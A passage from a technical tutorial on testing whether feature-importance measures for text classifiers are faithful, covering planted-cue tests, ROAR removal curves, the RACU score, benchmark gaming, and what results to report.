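| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
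| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

Random rankings scored at most 0.10 on the BiLSTM, so every measure found the cue more often than chance, but no measure was best for both models. Gradient length was nearly perfect on BERT but usually found only half of a two-token cue on the BiLSTM. Input times gradient found every single-token cue on the BiLSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token-in-context cue on IMDB. A good result with the simplest cue is therefore weak evidence that a measure will find slightly harder ones.

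A precision of about 0.5 could also mean that the BiLSTM relied on only one of the two tokens, in which case the gradient was right. That reliance probably doesn't fully explain the result, because integrated gradients with a different starting point reached 0.95 on both two-token cues in Toxicity.

These results come from a single training run per model, so small differences between measures mean little. The larger pattern agrees with the removal tests of Madsen and colleagues, who also found that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, and that integrated gradients rarely justify their extra computation. This agreement makes the pattern somewhat more credible because the two tests share hardly any assumptions.

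### One gradient, two verdicts

The first two rows of the table use exactly the same gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers for each word (768 of them in this BERT model), and the tester has to reduce the list to one score. Suppose two words have these shortened gradients:

- "great": (3, −3, 1, −1), with a mean of 0 and a length of √20 ≈ 4.5
- "movie": (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with a mean of 0.5 and a length of 1

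The length ranks "great" first. The mean ranks "movie" first, because the large positive and negative numbers for "great" cancel out.

On BERT, this choice moved the gradient from the best measure for two-token cues to one of the worst. The mean ranked the single-token cue first in 41% of IMDB reviews, but the cue's average rank across all reviews was 132. Its average rank in the other 59% must have been about 223, which is far down a typical review. This is probably because the mean keeps its sign, so a cue with a strongly negative mean falls towards the bottom.

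An earlier attempt to find single-token cues in SST2 with BERT used the mean variant of a gradient-based measure and succeeded only 12% to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this low success rate to the choice of variant. Rejecting all gradient-based measures because of that result would have ruled out the one that worked best.

Other settings also affect the scores. On BERT, integrated gradients starting from zeros scored 0.29 for the single-token cue in SST2, the same as input times gradient. Starting from the mask token raised this to 0.71, while using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference. LIME found the token-in-context cue in SST2 with a precision of 0.88 when it replaced words with the unknown-word token, but only 0.62 with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT handled the mask token less well because it had not seen that token in fine-tuning.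 The same problem affects removal tests on ordinary classifiers.

A tester should therefore use the same settings in the planted test and the removal test. If the settings differ, the two results apply to different importance measures.

### When the review agrees with the cue

A planted test can also contain redundancy. If the tester inserted #1 only into reviews that were already positive, "great" would duplicate #1 just as "liked" duplicated "great" in the film review. The classifier could use either or both, and nobody would know the correct ranking.

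The protocol prevents this by choosing the label at random. In about half the altered reviews, the cue contradicts the original label, so the review's own words do not help predict the new one. This is also why the classifier trained on the original data scores 50%. BERT's lowest score is 99.7%, so even if every error came from a review whose words contradicted the cue, the words overrode the cue in only about 0.6% of such reviews.

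The cue therefore decides nearly every prediction, but the words may still influence the model's confidence. They can also make some measures miss the cue. Suppose the classifier follows the cue when there is one and the words otherwise. In a review with "great" and a positive cue, either alone is enough for a positive prediction, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, as it did with "great" and "liked". If the cue is negative instead, removing it flips the prediction, so leave-one-out detects it.

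Bastings and colleagues also ran the test on texts where the cue always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results, but they did not test leave-one-out. LIME is less vulnerable than leave-one-out because it removes many words at a time, so "great" is often removed along with the cue. Testers who use leave-one-out should choose texts where the cue contradicts the original label.

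The other confounds are easier to control. Texts with either label receive the same number of extra tokens, so the insertion adds no length cue. In a paired task, the tester would have to plant the cue in the text that the measure covers.

### Whether success carries over to ordinary text

Madsen and colleagues object that a model, and therefore its explanations, may behave very differently on texts with a planted cue. In their view, the test can show only whether a measure detects known artificial cues. An ordinary review spreads its evidence over many words that modify one another, whereas #1 is a single token with one fixed meaning. The results of Bastings and colleagues support the objection, since a measure's success on one artificial cue did not even carry over to another.

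Planting a shortcut is still one of the few tests in which the correct answer is largely known. Sarpong and Commey value it because it gives a controlled record of what the model relied on, which passages marked by human annotators cannot provide. Madsen and colleagues themselves consider it the most valid of the earlier approaches they review. A failure is also more informative than a success, because if a measure cannot find a token that decides the prediction alone, there is little reason to trust it on subtler evidence with the same model.

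More natural cues answer part of the objection, but they make the correct explanation less certain. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in short extracts from IMDB reviews and trained GPT-2, a 2019 model that generates text from left to right. One name appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones, in 0.3% of the training data. Putting the "negative" actor into positive test reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. The name clearly affected the model's predictions, but the model still classified more than half of these reviews correctly, so a faithful explanation need not always rank the name first.

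Eshuijs and colleagues therefore tested whether a measure gave the planted name higher scores than a random name in the same review. LIME and their own method both did this better than integrated gradients. Their method traces the output of selected attention heads back to the input and needs only one run of the model, compared with LIME's 3,000. They did not test the length of the gradient, which was the best measure for BERT. A brief search found no 2026 repeat of the original protocol on newer language models.

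In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) ran known-answer tests on larger models, but for a different task. They prompted six models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families with worked examples. All but one of the examples in a prompt fitted two rules, and the remaining one showed which rule was right. As on BERT, the size of the gradient usually identified this example better than integrated gradients did, but no measure worked reliably across all tasks and models.

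Removing examples one at a time worked best overall, but it could miss the key example when the model already favoured the correct rule, because that preference duplicated the example's evidence. In one task, without the key example, Gemma 2 2B answered 98% of questions correctly when its preferred rule was right and 0.5% when the other rule was right. Each rule was right in half the questions, so removal could reveal the key example only about half the time. It ranked the example first in 56% of cases.

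### Preferences when there is nothing to find

In *Explanation Bias is a Product* (December 2025), Kamp, Bakker and Blok ran the opposite experiment, removing every cue. They trained classifiers on meaningless 20-token sequences with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, another mixed "table", "the" and full stops, and a third shuffled different punctuation marks. No token or position had any link to the label, so over many texts an unbiased measure should rank each position first equally often.

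They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, with ten random seeds each, and tested six measures: LIME, a version of SHAP, gradients, integrated gradients, and both kinds of gradient multiplied by the input. The classifiers performed at chance, as intended. They calculated bias as the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the distribution of top-ranked tokens and an even one. The table shows position bias on the dataset of full stops and commas.

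| Importance measure | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |

On ModernBERT, the gradient assigned much more importance to the start of the sequence. Integrated gradients spread importance more evenly across positions but assigned more to full stops than to commas. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on two of the three datasets and the same average position bias on the third, but it had more bias towards particular tokens on all three.

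Kamp and colleagues conclude that the bias probably comes from the explanation method. The classifier cannot have learned a useful preference from the data, but it may still have an arbitrary one from pretraining or the random seed, which a faithful measure would reflect. The differences between measures are stronger evidence for their conclusion, because the bias was 0.53 with one measure and 0.11 with another on the same classifiers.

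Neither comprehensiveness nor sufficiency detected any of this. On the shuffled punctuation marks, comprehensiveness was between 0.00 and 0.01 for every measure, and sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0.00. Sufficiency near zero would normally count as a good result. The heavily biased gradient scored about zero on both, like the other measures.

These scores could not detect a loss of performance because there was no performance to lose. They also measured the probability of the assigned label, which was chosen at random. A token that pushed the classifier towards one class would raise that probability in about half the texts and lower it in the rest, so even a large effect would average out to zero.

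Such preferences could distort a planted test if the cue always appeared in the same place. A measure that favours the first token would find every cue planted at the start. Planting cues at random positions prevents this, and reporting precision separately for early and late cues would reveal any remaining preference.

### When known answers and removal scores disagree

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of test directly in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, using time series rather than text. They planted a pattern in random noise and made it stronger or longer in one class. Measured against the pattern's known location, explanations were better for that class in seven of eight datasets, but by removal scores, they were better for the other class in six of eight. The two scores were at most weakly correlated, with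 correlations from −0.18 to 0.29.

Baer and colleagues caution that a network may use only part of a planted pattern, such as the point where it begins. The known location then marks where the pattern is in the data rather than what the model used, so a faithful explanation can receive a low score. A single-token cue largely avoids this problem, but their result is still a good reason to report both tests separately for each label.

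A tester can also use the single-token cue to check the removal test itself. If a ranking puts the cue first, masking the top-ranked word should lower accuracy on the cue test set from about 100% to 50%, because the other words do not predict the random labels. Masking a random 10% of the words hides the cue in only about one text in ten, so accuracy should stay near 95%. If a removal test does not show this gap for a ranking known to be correct, the test or the masking method is at fault, and the test's results on ordinary text are not yet worth interpreting.

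## Compute the score and state the verdict

Madsen and colleagues proposed RACU, the relative area between curves, to summarise the gap between the explanation and random curves in one number that readers can compare across papers, models and tasks. Dividing the area by the largest area expected puts datasets on a common scale, but it can also make a tiny gap look large.

### The formula on three points

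Let rᵢ be the share of words masked at level i, bᵢ the performance under random masking, pᵢ the performance when the importance measure chooses the words, and B the fully masked baseline. Then:

RACU = Σ ½(rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ)[(bᵢ − pᵢ) + (bᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)] / Σ ½(rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ)[(bᵢ − B) + (bᵢ₊₁ − B)]

Both sums add the areas of trapezoids between neighbouring levels. The upper sum is the raw area between the curves, and the lower sum is the area between the random curve and the fully masked baseline.

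Suppose the tester measures performance at 0%, 50% and 100% masking. The random curve is 90, 70, 50 and the explanation curve is 90, 55, 50.

- The gaps between the curves are 0, 15 and 0, so the raw area is ½ × 0.5 × (0 + 15) + ½ × 0.5 × (15 + 0) = 7.5.
- The random curve is 40, 20 and 0 points above the baseline, so the largest expected area is ½ × 0.5 × (40 + 20) + ½ × 0.5 × (20 + 0) = 20.
- RACU is 7.5 / 20 = 37.5%.

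A raw area of 7.5 means the explanation curve is on average 7.5 points below the random curve. Where the explanation curve is above the random curve, the area counts as negative.

The score is only roughly invariant to the step size, although Madsen and colleagues describe it as invariant. In the example, an explanation that brought performance down to 50 at the midpoint would have a raw area of 10 and a RACU of 50%, because the formula joins the points with straight lines. With steps of 10% and a random curve that falls in a straight line, the same calculation gives a limit of 90%. Smaller steps also change the curve under Recursive ROAR, and Madsen and colleagues expect masking one word at a time to raise the scores. Scores from tests with different step sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

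A single number also doesn't show the shape of the curve. Madsen and colleagues found that performance usually dropped most within the first 10% or 20% of masking, and that rankings of less important words were noisy. If a curve ran ten points below the random one in the first half and ten points above it in the second, RACU would be about zero even though the top-ranked words were well chosen. The number also wouldn't show a rise in performance, which can indicate label leakage.

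### How a small available drop distorts the score

The next table repeats the calculation for a paired task with an informative second text and for a dataset like the customer letters, where text length alone predicts the label with 89% accuracy.

| Case | Random curve | Explanation curve | Available drop | Raw area | RACU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample room | 90, 70, 50 | 90, 55, 50 | 40 | 7.5 | 37.5% |
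| Informative second text | 90, 85, 80 | 90, 80, 80 | 10 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Length almost enough | 90, 89.5, 89 | 90, 89.5, 89 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Same, explanation one point lower at the midpoint | 90, 89.5, 89 | 90, 88.5, 89 | 1 | 0.5 | 100% |

With the second text visible, the gap at the midpoint shrinks from 15 points to 5, yet RACU rises from 37.5% to 50%. RACU is correct as a share of the available drop, because the explanation curve has already reached the baseline at the midpoint. But a reader who sees only the percentages would think the importance measure had a larger effect on performance.

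In the length example, the largest expected area is only 0.5, so a one-point error from an unlucky seed moves RACU up or down by 100 percentage points. If the random curve were one point lower at its midpoint, the largest expected area would be zero and the score undefined. Madsen and colleagues warn of such chaotic values, and of wide confidence intervals, when the fully masked baseline stays high.

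Real scores can also rank differently by RACU than by raw area. In the masked fine-tuning tests, the gradient had a higher RACU on SNLI than on SST2 (62.2% against 40.4%) but a smaller raw area (8.9 points against 12.2). Madsen and colleagues report the raw area in that paper because some scores exceed 100%, but it is worth reporting for every measure, together with the available drop.

### Recursive ROAR scores on three datasets

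Madsen and colleagues scored their importance measures with Recursive ROAR on all eight datasets. The table shows RACU in per cent for three of these datasets, with 95% confidence intervals over five seeds in brackets.

| Model and measure | SNLI | Diabetes | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, attention | 36.5 (33.0 to 39.5) | 66.5 (53.5 to 73.0) | 7.6 (0.8 to 15.5) |
| BiLSTM, gradient | 18.7 (15.2 to 23.8) | 57.4 (50.4 to 65.2) | 1.0 (−3.1 to 3.8) |
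| BiLSTM, input times gradient | −10.7 (−16.4 to −4.0) | 33.7 (18.0 to 40.7) | 0.8 (−2.7 to 3.5) |
| BiLSTM, integrated gradients | −13.9 (−18.9 to −8.9) | 11.4 (−3.6 to 19.8) | 4.9 (3.1 to 7.6) |
| RoBERTa, gradient | 50.7 (49.9 to 51.8) | 57.9 (38.1 to 72.3) | 18.2 (4.4 to 30.0) |
| RoBERTa, input times gradient | 41.0 (40.5 to 41.4) | 53.4 (24.1 to 76.6) | 8.8 (−14.0 to 31.5) |
| RoBERTa, integrated gradients | 56.7 (55.6 to 57.7) | 26.1 (1.0 to 38.1) | 12.5 (5.5 to 23.8) |

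The intervals are widest for RoBERTa on the two hospital datasets. On Diabetes, input times gradient could be weakly to strongly faithful, and on Anemia its interval includes zero. The three RoBERTa intervals on Anemia all overlap, so the scores do not show which measure is best there.

These wide intervals probably have more to do with dataset size than with how far performance could fall. The hospital datasets have 8,066 and 4,262 training records, while SNLI has about 549,000 training pairs, so models trained on the hospital data with different seeds are likely to differ more. A small available drop cannot explain the wide intervals, because RoBERTa's performance could fall by 31 points on Diabetes and 45 on Anemia. On SNLI it could fall by only 20, yet the intervals are about two points wide or less. The width of an interval is therefore not a reliable guide to how far performance could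 have fallen.

### The reversal on SNLI

On SNLI, integrated gradients ranked last of the four measures for the BiLSTM and first of the three for RoBERTa. The RoBERTa ranking may suggest that the method works well for that model. The small available drop weakens the evidence that it misleads users of the BiLSTM.

The BiLSTM's performance can fall by only 11 points on SNLI, so the random curve can average at most about 11 points above the baseline. A RACU of −13.9% therefore corresponds to a raw area of at most 1.5 points, or about 0.8 if the random curve falls linearly. The same calculation for RoBERTa gives a raw area of about 6 to 11 points with the opposite sign. If the hypothesis carried no information about the label and the BiLSTM could lose 44 points, the same raw area would give a RACU of only about −3.5%.

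The negative score is unlikely to be due to chance, since its confidence interval is well below zero. But the interval covers only variation between training runs, not systematic error. If a label leak like the one the BiLSTM showed on SNLI under plain ROAR raised the explanation curve by an average of one or two points, that would be enough to turn a score near zero into −13.9%.

The reversal is still informative about how the measures rank. The plain gradient scored 33 percentage points more than integrated gradients for the BiLSTM, but 6 points less for RoBERTa. Within each model, both measures share the same random curve and baseline, so the available drop can widen the gap between them but cannot change which one scores higher.

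Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, and that they cannot recommend one measure for general use. The BiLSTM results show the task dependence most clearly. Attention scored 36.5% on SNLI and integrated gradients scored −13.9%, but on the film reviews in SST, integrated gradients scored 37.8% and attention 15.7%. A measure that does well on film reviews therefore still needs to be tested on the task in question.

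### Why scores from two models are hard to compare

Dividing by the area above the fully masked baseline removes only one of the differences between models. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show that a perfect explanation can still score differently on different models. They used a version of comprehensiveness that averages the drop in output over every removal step, and applied it to two models that each compute a weighted sum of four inputs. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Removing the inputs in the correct order, from largest weight to smallest, gives 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, only because the second relies mostly on one input.

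Redundancy also lowers the best possible score. In another of their examples, a model accepts either input of a pair as evidence, as in case B of the film review, and no ranking can score above 0.60. For a similar model that needs both inputs of each pair, a ranking can reach 0.925.

Edin and colleagues therefore search for the best and worst removal order for each text and rescale the score:

rescaled score = (score − worst) / (best − worst)

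On short Yelp reviews, the best possible score averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Searching for the best possible score took about ten minutes for a 512-token text. Because the search needs a fixed classifier, it suits masked fine-tuning better than ROAR.

Rescaling mostly reordered the models, not the importance measures. On AG-News, a dataset of news articles, the rank correlation between the original and rescaled comprehensiveness scores was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for measures. On SNLI the correlations were closer, at 0.71 for models and 0.81 for measures, and for sufficiency the correlation was higher for models (1.0) than for measures (0.86). Still, when a table covers several models, comparisons between measures within one model are usually the most reliable.

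### Raising the score without improving the explanation

Rescaling also does not stop people from inflating comprehensiveness and sufficiency without improving the explanations. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised both scores sharply while leaving the classifier's predictions and explanations on ordinary text practically unchanged. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

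They exploited the fact that texts with words removed look different from ordinary texts. For each classifier and importance measure, they trained a second BERT model to detect three kinds of input:

1. If the text is intact, the system returns the original classifier's prediction.
2. If only the highlighted words remain, it gives the explained label a probability of 1, which maximises sufficiency.
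3. If the highlighted words are missing, it gives that label a probability of 0, which maximises comprehensiveness.

In one example, a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 on the whole review and 0.4 without the highlighted words, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The altered system returns 0 when those words are removed, which raises the score to 0.7. The table shows comprehensiveness on two datasets, with the top 10% of words as the explanation.

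| Importance measure | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, altered | BoolQ, original | BoolQ, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The F1 score stayed at 92.4% on the film reviews and 58.4% on BoolQ. Random words in the altered system scored far higher than LIME did with the original classifier. Sufficiency rose less, by an average of 0.05 on the film reviews and 0.20 on BoolQ, because the original classifier was already confident given only the highlighted words. The detector sometimes misclassified intact text as altered. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the F1 score fell from 71.4% to 70.3% with attention.

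Hsia and colleagues conclude that these scores are unsuitable as benchmarks. Their argument is strongest for leaderboards, where developers can change the classifier to improve their scores. When a tester compares several measures on one ordinary classifier, the classifier has no hidden detector, but it may still give strange predictions on masked text. A high score for randomly chosen words is a useful warning sign in both situations.

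A test can still be gamed when its classifier is trained on masked text. Hsia and colleagues also targeted EVAL-X, which gives the highlighted words to a separate classifier trained on randomly masked texts. Using only the original classifier's predicted label, they highlighted the words that occurred most disproportionately with that label in the training data. With ten such words, EVAL-X labelled 83.7% of the film reviews correctly. With 100 words it labelled 92.4% correctly, almost the same as the original classifier's 92.5% on whole reviews. Comparing an importance measure with a model-blind ranking helps detect high scores obtained this way.

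Researchers still optimise area scores and use them to evaluate explanations. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the areas under two curves, one for inserting features and one for deleting them. It acknowledges that such scores can depend on the test settings, and measures how they vary across different ways of altering the input. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* removes at most 20% of the tokens and compares removing the most important first with removing the least important first, so two random orders should score close to zero. A brief search found only one later paper that uses RACU, Madsen and colleagues' own work on masked fine-tuning.

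### From the curves to a verdict

The tester should read the fully masked baseline first, then the random curve, then the explanation curve, since the first two determine what the third can show. Several patterns can occur together. For example, a high baseline forces the random curve to be fairly flat, so a flat random curve suggests redundancy only if the baseline leaves room for a large drop.

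| Pattern | What the tester may conclude | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation curve is clearly below the random one | The measure is faithful to some degree for this task and type of model, or for this classifier if the test used masked fine-tuning | Compare it with a model-blind ranking |
| The explanation curve is level with the random one | Under plain ROAR, nothing; under Recursive ROAR with a large available drop, the ranking is probably little better than chance | Use smaller steps and plant a shortcut |
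| Performance rises as the tester masks more words | Label leakage is likely if the rise exceeds the variation between seeds, and a retraining test may understate faithfulness | Train a classifier on the mask pattern alone, then explain the predicted label |
| The fully masked baseline is close to the intact score | A flat curve proves nothing, and RACU may be unstable | Find out whether length or the second text predicts the label, then change the data or mask both texts |
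| The random curve stays high although the available drop is large | The evidence is probably repeated or spread over many words | Search for duplicates, and mask top-ranked words separately and together |

Madsen and colleagues go further than the second row and call a measure unfaithful if its Recursive ROAR curve is not significantly below the random curve. This rule is too strict with steps of 10% or small datasets, where redundancy or noise can hide a real gap.

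### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use importance measures. It covers the output explained, what counts as a feature, the random seeds, the uncertainty and at least one measure of faithfulness. It has no separate item for the fully masked baseline or for duplicates, and a removal test on text needs both. A report should state:

- **The label explained.** Say whether the explanations were for the correct or the predicted label. Madsen and colleagues could find no documentation of this choice for the comparable tests that do not retrain.
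- **The text masked.** In a paired task, name the text that stayed visible. Say also whether the tester masked or deleted words, and whether the model cut off long inputs.
- **The step size.** Give it as a percentage or a number of words, and say whether the tester recomputed the explanation after each step.
- **The seeds.** Give the number of training runs and a confidence interval for each score.
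- **The fully masked baseline.** Report it with the intact score, the majority guess and the available drop, and print the raw area next to RACU.
- **The handling of duplicates.** Describe any search for repeated passages within texts and for near-identical texts in the training and test sets, and say what the tester removed.

For RoBERTa on SNLI, for example, the tester could write that integrated gradients scored 56.7% under Recursive ROAR with steps of 10%, over five seeds. The tester would add that the explanations were for the correct label, and that masking only the premise left an available drop of 20 points.
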